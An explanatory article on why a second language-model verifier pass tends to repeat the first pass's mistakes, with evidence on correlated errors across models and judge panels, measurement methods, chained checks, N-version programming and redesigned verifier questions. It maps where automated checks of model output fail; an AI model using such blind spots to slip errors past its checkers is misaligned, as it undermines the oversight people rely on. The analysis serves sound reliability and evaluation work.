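# Making a second language-model check independent of the first: the question, the evidence and the burden of proof

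## Why a second check repeats the first one's mistakes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, answer fluently whether or not the answer is right, so developers often call a model a second time to check the first call's output. This is sensible because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factorization, where finding the prime factors of a number is hard and confirming them is trivial.

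The first pass is the call whose output needs checking, and the second pass, or verifier pass, is the later call that checks it. The two may run on the same model or on different ones. Either way, the second pass helps only when it is right where the first pass was wrong, and a good deal of evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the two are often wrong on the same cases.

There are two common ways to set up a verifier. In the simpler one, the verifier receives an artifact, such as a piece of code, a proof or an exam answer, and decides whether it is correct. Zhou and colleagues studied verifiers of this sort, in which the model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the other setup, a first pass has already judged the artifact, and the verifier decides whether to uphold or overturn that verdict. It is then easy to confuse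 whether the artifact is correct with whether the verdict is correct. If a code change contains a bug and the first pass called it defective, the code is wrong but the verdict is right, so the verifier should uphold the verdict.

Suppose a first pass reads 1,000 proposed changes to a program's code and labels each one "defective" or "sound", and suppose 850 of its labels are right. A second pass then reviews all 1,000 labels. When it upholds one of the 150 wrong labels it commits a false accept: it passes something that is wrong. When it overturns one of the 850 right labels it commits a false reject, or false alarm. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one, so false rejects add up fast. A verifier that corrected 60 wrong labels but overturned 8% of the right ones would leave more errors than it found. (Published papers name these errors inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues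 count acceptance as the positive outcome, so their "false positive" is a false accept; a paper that counts a detected bug as the positive outcome means a false reject by the same words.)

Ideally, the two passes would be conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true answer, an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The definition includes the true answer because two competent passes agree most of the time simply by both being right. A second pass that labels the 1,000 changes afresh might also be right 85% of the time, on defective and sound changes alike. Under conditional independence, it would repeat the first pass's error on 15% of the 150 changes that the first pass got wrong, which is 22 or 23 changes, and would disagree on the other 127 or so. It would also disagree on about 127 changes that the first pass had labelled correctly, so a disagreement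 would show that one label is wrong but not which one. If the second pass instead erred on exactly the same 150 changes, its accuracy would still be 85%, but the two passes would never disagree and the check would catch no errors.

Repeating a check helps with errors the verifier sometimes catches, but it is nearly useless against a blind spot, a kind of error the verifier almost never catches. If a verifier has a 30% chance of catching an error on each independent run, ten runs will all miss it less than 3% of the time. If the chance is 1%, ten runs will all miss it about 90% of the time.

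### Different models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models. Random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

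With other features held fixed, pairs of models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on HELM. On HELM, agreement also rose by about 5.5 points with each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, and by more when both were accurate. This is a problem for anyone choosing a verifier, since the natural choice is the most accurate model available.

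Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so two models with little in common might still choose the same one more often than random picking would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how attractive the wrong answers to each question were, and counted only agreement beyond that level. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike, by a measure based on text compression, and 0.09 for the least alike. Tempting options therefore seem to explain only part of the overlap. The distinction hardly matters to someone building a check, because an option that tempts every model also makes the second pass fail.

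Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' data predate 2025. Newer models are more accurate, but the 2026 measurements do not show that they are more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.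 Taking a majority vote does not necessarily correct the errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Wrong reference answers could make models appear to share more errors than they do, because every model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random and saw little change, but their ten open-weight judges (smaller models that anyone can download) were right only about 63% of the time. For judges that are right 92% of the time, faulty labels could make up a much larger share of the apparent errors. This probably inflates the 7.7 somewhat, but it seems unlikely to account for most of Kim and colleagues' result, which rests on models that err often.

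A model's ability to check answers is linked to its ability to produce them, so the studies above that measure only answering are still relevant, even though a model may spot a fault in a solution it could not have produced. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a verifier rose almost linearly with its ability to solve the problems, with a correlation above 0.9. Their case studies suggest that one reason is that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are checking. A verifier that does this will approve a wrong answer whenever it arrives at the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, the grader marked shared errors as correct and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

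### Errors that repetition does not expose

A simpler check than using another model is to run the same one several times and distrust any answer that varies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this check misses. They took a model's single most likely answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with random variation, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Within the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

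Self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, were harder to detect. Tan and colleagues scored how well detectors separated errors from right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector that looks for disagreement among samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which is about the simplest second check possible, scored 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

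Those results came from 2024 models, but later models show the same pattern. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions, changing the wording, the order of the options or the language. Sixty percent of the wrong answers came from cases where the model's answers were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. Consistency was still informative, since by their counts about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, against 34% of the rest. But checking for consistency misses the errors a model makes every time,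 which a second pass most needs to find.

Tan and colleagues thought that two models mostly do not share their stable errors, because Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which both of their models were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the errors were independent. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a 9.6% overlap is small but may still be well above chance.

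The reasoning that current models write before they answer may be part of the cause. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. This suggests that a rerun is likely to repeat the errors a reasoning model still makes, though the on/off test covers only one model family. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the result is not an argument against using it.

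### A verifier of a different kind

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a verifier built on a different principle makes different mistakes. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, while the ordinary judges reason before giving a verdict. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against rubrics (lists of criteria), and human raters had graded the same material.

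The comparison used each decision model's twelve most confident errors on each of seven datasets. The language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on Jev's 84 errors, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50.3% would have done so, given how often each judge gives that wrong answer on similar items. For the Decider, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected under independence. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated the errors nearly as often.

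It is less clear how much of this is error in the ordinary sense. On datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers are defensible. The samples are also small and deliberately extreme. Over all of Jev's errors the excess was lower, between 19 and 34 percentage points on six of the seven datasets and about 9 on the other. And the Decider is itself a language model with further training, some of it on labels from a model related to one of the judges. Even with these caveats, the overlap limited the gain from combining models. Letting a decision model settle the easy items and passing the doubtful ones to one of the three judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

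### Stronger first passes make less visible errors

A second check can also fail because the work it is checking looks right. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the drop is not just due to strong models failing on harder problems.

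Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest why a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch. A weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, so a reader can reject it without knowing the right answer. A strong model tends to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so every later step agrees with the one before. Authorship may matter as well as quality, since some models overlook errors in their own work that they catch in another's. Most of the 15 models date from 2024, though Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in a supplementary test with reasoning models. Later figures from Hossain and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones.

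Improving the first pass over the 1,000 code changes does not by itself make the second pass easier. A better first pass may leave 80 wrong labels instead of 150, but those 80 are likely to come with more plausible reasons.

A designer who wants the second pass to make different mistakes from the first can change the question, the evidence, the burden of proof or the model. The question could change from whether a label is right to whether some input makes the code fail. The second pass could see the first pass's explanation or only the code, and it could also get material the first pass never had, such as the output of a test run. The burden of proof determines how much the second pass must show to overturn a label, and which label stands if it can't show enough.

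## Measuring how independent two passes are

A developer can use a set of items with known answers to measure whether a new prompt or a new source of evidence has made a second pass more independent. The developer runs the first pass on the items and sorts its outputs into right and wrong. The developer then gives the second pass all the wrong outputs and a random sample of the right ones, without labeling which are which, and counts how often both passes are wrong on the same item.

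Take the 1,000 code changes again, and suppose that half of them are defective. The first pass accepts all 500 sound changes, but also 150 of the 500 defective ones, so 850 of its labels are right, as before. The second pass labels the changes afresh and also accepts every sound change and 150 defective ones. The 500 defective changes might then divide like this:

| Defective changes | Second pass accepts | Second pass rejects | Total |
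|---|---|---|---|
| First pass accepts | 77 | 73 | 150 |
| First pass rejects | 73 | 277 | 350 |

The second pass accepts 51% of the defective changes that the first pass missed, but only 21% of those it caught. If the two passes' errors were independent, both figures would be 30%. Sound changes need a separate table, because independence is conditional on the true answer. If the developer kept only 100 of the 850 right labels, each has to count as 8.5 in the tables.

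The procedure changes slightly when the first pass writes an answer instead of judging someone else's work. Every wrong answer is then an error by the first pass, so the second row is empty. The developer can still measure how often the verifier accepts those wrong answers, and whether two different checks accept the same ones.

Small samples make the result imprecise. With 150 first-pass errors, the gap between 51% and 21% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell strong overlap from none but not weak overlap from none. Several wrong answers to one question also provide less information than the same number of wrong answers to different questions, so it is safer to use one error per question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. In one of those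 studies, checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the difficulty of the problem may explain part of it.

Nothing substitutes well for known answers when measuring how independent two passes are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that, with agreement counts alone, enough disagreement can prove that two judges cannot both meet a given standard of accuracy, but agreement cannot prove that either of them is right.

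### Why planted errors mislead

The test is whether the second pass catches the errors this first pass makes, and neither planted errors nor collections of other models' mistakes sample those errors. Both are convenient. A developer who plants an error, for example by flipping a sign in a proof or deleting a line of code, already knows what the verifier should find. But as Han (2026) points out in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of the ones its own generator tends to make.

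Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors when a stronger model made them. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a verifier accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions, but that result may not carry over to the mistakes a strong model makes unprompted. Gupta and Joshi also note that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, while a verifier's errors shift as the model it checks improves. The measurement therefore needs repeating whenever the first-pass model changes.

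The test should also present errors to the verifier in the same form as in actual use. Han cites a 2025 test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

### The joint error rate of two passes

Let a1 be the share of wrong items that the first pass accepts, and a2 the share that the second pass accepts. If the errors are independent given the truth, both passes accept a wrong item with probability a1·a2. Otherwise, the difference between the true joint rate and a1·a2 is the covariance of the two errors. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(a1(1−a1)) and √(a2(1−a2)), gives the error correlation φ (phi), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Rearranging gives the joint false-accept rate:

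joint false-accept rate = a1·a2 + φ·√(a1(1−a1)·a2(1−a2))

In the example, both error rates are 0.3, so the joint rate is 0.09 + 0.21φ, and the table's 77 shared errors out of 500 give a φ of about 0.3. When the two rates are equal, φ equals the difference between the two percentages, which here is 51% minus 21%.

Suppose the team merges only the changes that both passes accept. With one pass, 500 of the 650 accepted changes are sound, or 0.769. With two, the share is 0.867 at φ = 0.3, 0.900 at φ = 0.1 and 0.917 at φ = 0. Even a fairly correlated second pass therefore removes almost half of the defective changes that the first one accepted. Lowering φ from 0.3 to 0.1 removes about 21 more, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0, which is full independence, removes only about another 10.

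The largest possible φ depends on the two passes' error rates. If the first pass accepts 30% of wrong items and the second accepts 10%, φ cannot exceed about 0.51, even when the first pass accepts every wrong item that the second accepts. It therefore makes sense to report φ with both rates, and not to compare it across pairs of passes whose rates differ widely.

The joint rate can also fall without the passes becoming more independent. If a2 dropped from 30% to 10% and φ stayed at 0.3, the two passes would jointly accept 7% of wrong items instead of 15%. A prompt that tells the verifier to be suspicious could cause this drop just by making it reject more items, both right and wrong.

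### Strictness and sharpness

A developer has to look at a verifier's results on both right and wrong work to find out whether a prompt has made it better at telling them apart or only more inclined to reject. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about decisions under uncertainty, provides two measures for this. It models the verifier as giving each item a score for how faulty it looks and rejecting items that score above a threshold. It assumes that the scores for right work and for wrong work follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for wrong work. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, so a verifier with a lower c rejects work on weaker signs of a fault.

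Call the share of wrong items that the verifier rejects its hit rate, and the share of right items that it rejects its false-alarm rate. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a verifier has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The z values are 0.842 and −0.842, so d' is 1.68 and c is 0. A developer then rewrites the prompt, and the rates rise to 0.92 and 0.39. The z values become 1.405 and −0.279, so d' is still 1.68 but c falls to −0.56. The verifier now flags more work as wrong, but it is no better at distinguishing errors from correct work.

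On the 1,000 labels, 150 of them wrong, the new prompt catches 138 errors instead of 120, but it also raises about 332 false alarms instead of 170. Only the verifier's threshold has moved, and whether that helps depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The hit rate alone would suggest a clear improvement. Gupta and Joshi use a cruder index, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, to predict how well a checker works in training. Here that index falls from 0.60 to 0.53, which suggests that the verifier got worse.

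The measure d' assumes bell curves of equal width, and real verifiers may not fit that assumption. If the widths differ, changing the threshold alone will shift d' somewhat, so a small rise deserves little weight. A more direct test is to run the old prompt at several levels of strictness, for instance by asking for a confidence score and varying the cut-off, and check whether the new prompt catches more errors at the same false-alarm rate.

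A more capable second pass may have a higher d' on every kind of error without being more independent of the first, because it may still be weakest where the first pass is weakest. To distinguish capability from independence, an evaluator can calculate d' once for the errors that the first pass missed and once for those it caught, using the same correct items both times. A change that makes the passes more independent narrows the gap between these two values.

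### Chains of correlated checks

Some systems run many checks and accept an answer only if it passes all of them. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a rule for these systems from Bayes' theorem. Each check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by the check's true-accept rate divided by its false-accept rate. Suppose 55% of answers are correct, and each check accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each check passed then multiplies the odds by four, so 83% of accepted answers are correct after one check, 95% after two, and 99.92% after five.

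The rule requires the checks' errors to be independent given the truth, as Aksu acknowledges. Aksu also proves that no number of verifiers working from the same evidence can do better than the best possible single decision from that evidence. The paper left open how a chain of partly correlated checks would behave, and Han took up that problem in July 2026.

Han supposes that each wrong answer has its own chance of getting past the verifier. Nobody observes this latent false-accept rate directly, but it explains why repeated checks catch a smaller and smaller share of the remaining errors. Say that half of the first pass's errors are easy to miss, with a 50% chance of passing any check, and half are easy to spot, with a 10% chance. The first check accepts 30% of the errors. Five out of six of these survivors are the easily missed kind, so a second check accepts 43% of the survivors. A third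 accepts 48% of those still left, because an even larger share of them are easy to miss.

In general, the probability that a wrong answer passes k checks is the average of its latent rate raised to the power k. This is larger than the average rate raised to the power k, the figure that independence would imply, unless all errors are equally hard to catch. Han worked through a case in which half the answers are correct, the average false-accept rate is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

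| Number of checks | Share correct if errors were independent | Actual share correct | Independence understates failures by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | – |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.913 | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 20 times |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 | about 3,000 times |

The figures for two checks match those from the joint-error formula above. After that the gap widens quickly, because the errors that reach each new check are harder to catch. In this example, the first check accepts 30% of the errors that reach it, while the fifth accepts 74%. If errors were independent, each added check would shrink the failure rate by a constant factor. Here the rate eventually shrinks only as a power of the number of checks, so doubling the number of checks cuts failures to about a third.

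Blind spots shared by every check limit how accurate the accepted answers can be. If half of the first pass's answers are correct and 10% of its errors pass every check, at most about 91% of the accepted answers will be correct, however many checks are run.

More checks can make results worse, because verifiers also reject some right answers, such as valid code written in an unusual style. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty. It falls because a long chain leaves few answers except those that nearly always pass, and in this example more of those are wrong than right. Han notes that when a system can replace each rejected answer with a new attempt, false rejects mostly add time rather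 than reduce accuracy. A second pass over existing verdicts gets no new attempts, so more checks could make its results worse.

Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. The verifier runs twice on each of the first pass's errors. If s is the share of errors it accepts both times and m is its overall acceptance rate across these runs, then (s − m²) / (m(1 − m)) is φ for two checks with the same false-accept rate. If φ is close to zero, further runs are a cheap way to gain reliability. If it is large, Han recommends spending the money on a different kind of check.

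Blind spots take many more verdicts to detect. In Han's simulations, with five verdicts per error, errors that always pass could barely be distinguished from errors that pass 97% of the time, and it took 50 to tell them apart clearly. The difference matters because only errors that always pass cap reliability at 91%.

All of Han's tests used synthetic data. With 4,000 simulated items and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per item gave an estimate of 0.274. A curve fitted to eight verdicts predicted a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, when the true value was 0.953. Because the simulations came from the same family of models as the theory, these results show that the estimates work when the theory is true. They are not evidence that real verifiers fit the theory, and Han had not yet published measurements of real verifiers.

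The theory also assumes that verdicts are exchangeable, meaning that every check has the same chance of accepting a given wrong answer and that nothing else connects their verdicts. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one verifier, but it poorly describes two passes deliberately made different, since the aim is for each to catch errors that the other tends to miss. Han's correlation also cannot be negative, because it is a variance divided by a positive number. The two-pass formula suits unlike passes better because it takes a separate error rate for each pass and whatever value of φ the developer measures.

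### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel that decides by majority raises the same problem, and here there are measurements on real models. If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of φ, the share of votes that are wrong varies from item to item as much as it would with this number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)·φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The majority human label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise the total above about 2.6.

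Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member alone, at 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Items with more disagreement may exaggerate the problem, because their "correct" answer is partly a matter of opinion. On a separate test, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. That estimate is rough because it comes from drawing labels at random from each item's pool, not from following individual people.

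The most useful results for designing a second pass are those on changes that failed to help. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding random variation to the answers left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Picking one judge from each family lowered it to 1.93, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. None of these changes altered the judges' question or the material they saw, so the study leaves open whether changing either would help.

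Effective votes summarize how much the votes vary but do not determine the panel's accuracy. Aksu shows that a majority vote with correlated judges can still approach perfect accuracy as the panel grows, provided there are no items that the typical judge is more likely to get wrong than right. A larger panel is more likely to get such items wrong. Two passes with φ = 0.3 count as 1.54 effective votes, which is a convenient way to express the loss, but the table of joint errors is more informative.

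### Lessons from N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs while the system runs. This could make a system very reliable if the versions failed independently. Aircraft and railway engineers adopted the technique in some safety systems, but its cost kept it rare elsewhere. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

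The best-known test of the independence assumption is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and did not allow them to discuss the work with one another. They then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

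Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases. The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the examples they give are misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways. Several programs contained a wrong array index, but Knight and Leveson classed those errors as uncorrelated. They suggest that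 common faults may be those that ordinary testing tends to miss.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the experiment. The original paper concerned one small program and did not claim that the technique never works. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that in the same data, groups of three versions voting by majority were on average ten times more reliable than single versions. Some groups were still worse than some single programs. Correlated checks can therefore be well worth having, but the average benefit does not guarantee that a particular pair will help.

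A model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explains why separate work does not produce independent errors. In Littlewood and colleagues' account of it, each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In one small example from their review, a single program fails 0.58% of the time, so two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time if their failures were independent across inputs. They actually both fail 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often, because nearly all the failures fall on the same few inputs.

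The mathematics is the same as Han's, with difficult inputs in place of errors that are easy to miss. Hiding each pass's work from the other therefore cannot by itself make their errors independent, because the same inputs would still be difficult for both.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams deliberately build by different methods, a practice engineers call forced diversity. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes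 this result as theoretically possible.

In the earlier example with two kinds of error, half of the errors had a 50% chance of passing a check and half had a 10% chance. Running that check twice gives a joint false-accept rate of 0.13 and a φ of 0.19. Suppose the second run is replaced with a different check that has the opposite weakness, so that each error passes one check with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. Each check still accepts 30% of errors, but both accept the same error only 5% of the time, compared with 9% under independence, and φ falls to −0.19. If half of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 0.885 to 0.952, even though neither check is more accurate than the original.

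The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a pair. Two methods can look quite different and still do badly on the same inputs, and the second has to do well on the inputs where the first does badly. Among the 36 pairs of models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. But those judges all answered the same question about the same text, so they were closer to separate versions in Eckhardt and Lee's sense than to different methods in Littlewood and Miller's. Knight and Leveson thought that chance was not a reliable source of diversity, and recommended doing what hardware engineers do, which is to work out which failures their components share and then change the designs to remove them. For a second pass, the place to start is the table of joint errors, because it identifies the errors that both passes missed.

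## Changing the question the verifier is asked

Once the table of joint errors shows which mistakes both passes miss, the easiest thing to change is the question. Rewording it is unlikely to be enough. New wording did not help the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, probably because every version still asked for the same judgment. A new question is more likely to help if it requires the model to do work the first pass did not.

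A model asked "Is this correct?" is free to choose how it checks. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this goes wrong in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. They gave flawed proofs of olympiad-level problems to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, with a general grading prompt. One proof combined two inequalities invalidly, and the verifier repeated the step and approved the proof. Another left a case analysis incomplete, and the verifier made up the missing justification and passed it. Both failures were common in all the models they examined. In the second case the model evidently had enough mathematics to fill the gap, but the question did not require it to report the gap.

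### Seven questions and the work they require

The table gives a short instruction for each of seven alternatives.

| Question | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
| Refutation | Try to show that this code change breaks the program. Name the line and what goes wrong. If your best attempt fails, say so. |
| Counterexample | Give one permitted input for which this function returns the wrong result, and the result it should return. Otherwise answer "none found". |
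| Both sides | Write the best case that the change is sound and the best case that it is defective. Then decide which case the code supports. |
| Backwards | One number in this problem is hidden. Assume that the final answer is 90 and work out the hidden number. |
| Separate facts | When did the Mexican-American War start and end? |
| Repair | Make the fewest edits that would make this proof correct and complete, and list them. If it needs none, return it unchanged. |
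| One error type | For each theorem the proof uses, check that its conditions hold. Ignore everything else. |

Asking a model to refute an argument makes it look for the place where the argument fails. A model that instead follows the argument from start to finish tends to miss the plausible errors that strong models make. The verifier should try to refute the first pass's verdict. If the first pass called a code change sound, the verifier should look for a fault in the code. If the first pass called it defective, the verifier should try to show that the alleged fault cannot occur. A prompt that attacks the code in both cases pushes every verdict toward "defective" and will rarely correct the first pass's false alarms.

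A counterexample is more specific and easy to check, since anyone can run the function on the input. The False Lemma Verifier, one of the prompts in Naik and colleagues' study, has the model test each stated lemma on small cases such as simple graphs or small integers. It rejected very few correct proofs but missed many errors. One would expect this from a search for counterexamples. A true statement has none, even when the argument for it is bad, and a model that finds none may simply not have looked for long.

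Arguing both sides makes the model write out the case against its preferred verdict, which it might otherwise never consider. The model must then judge the two cases, which seems to be a separate skill. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) defines this skill as holding a position against wrong challenges and yielding to correct ones. Neither rechecking the answer nor voting among many samples supplied it, and the paper instead trains models on opposition they generate themselves. A model without such training may therefore favor the better-written case, whether or not it is true.

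Working backwards suits problems with a definite numerical answer. The verifier sees the proposed answer and the problem with one of its numbers masked, and tries to recover that number. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 6 pens, leaving 90. If the first pass added the 6 by mistake and answered 102, a verifier with the box size masked would solve 12x − 6 = 102 and get 9, which contradicts the 8 in the problem. But a verifier that misreads "gives away" in the same way would solve 12x + 6 = 102, get 8, and approve the error. The backward check is therefore better at catching calculation slips than misreadings that both passes share.

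A verifier can start from the task to catch a misreading. Another of Naik and colleagues' prompts has the model state what the problem requires, then what the proof proves, and then compare the two. The system in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which diagnoses failed runs by AI agents, goes further. It writes down how the task should go before it reads any of the agent's steps, so that a mistake in the run does not influence that description.

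*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced Chain-of-Verification, a method that checks a draft by asking separate factual questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers "Chicago", and the revised list leaves her out. The model has to recall a fact to answer that question, whereas it could answer "Is this list correct?" by rereading the list.

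Dhuliawala and colleagues compared versions that differed in what the model could see while it answered the questions. In the joint version, one call writes and answers the questions with the draft still in view. In the two-step version, a second call sees only the questions. The factored version gives each question a call of its own. The table shows the share of listed names that were right when Llama 65B, a 2023 model, answered two sets of list questions:

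| Method | People by profession and birthplace (56 questions) | Members of Wikipedia categories (55 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 32% | 22% |

On the harder category questions, most of the gain appeared only when the model could not see its draft. Hiding the draft mattered less on 418 factual questions with several answers each. There, a score combining precision and completeness rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint version, which shows the model its draft, and to 0.48 with the factored version, which hides it.

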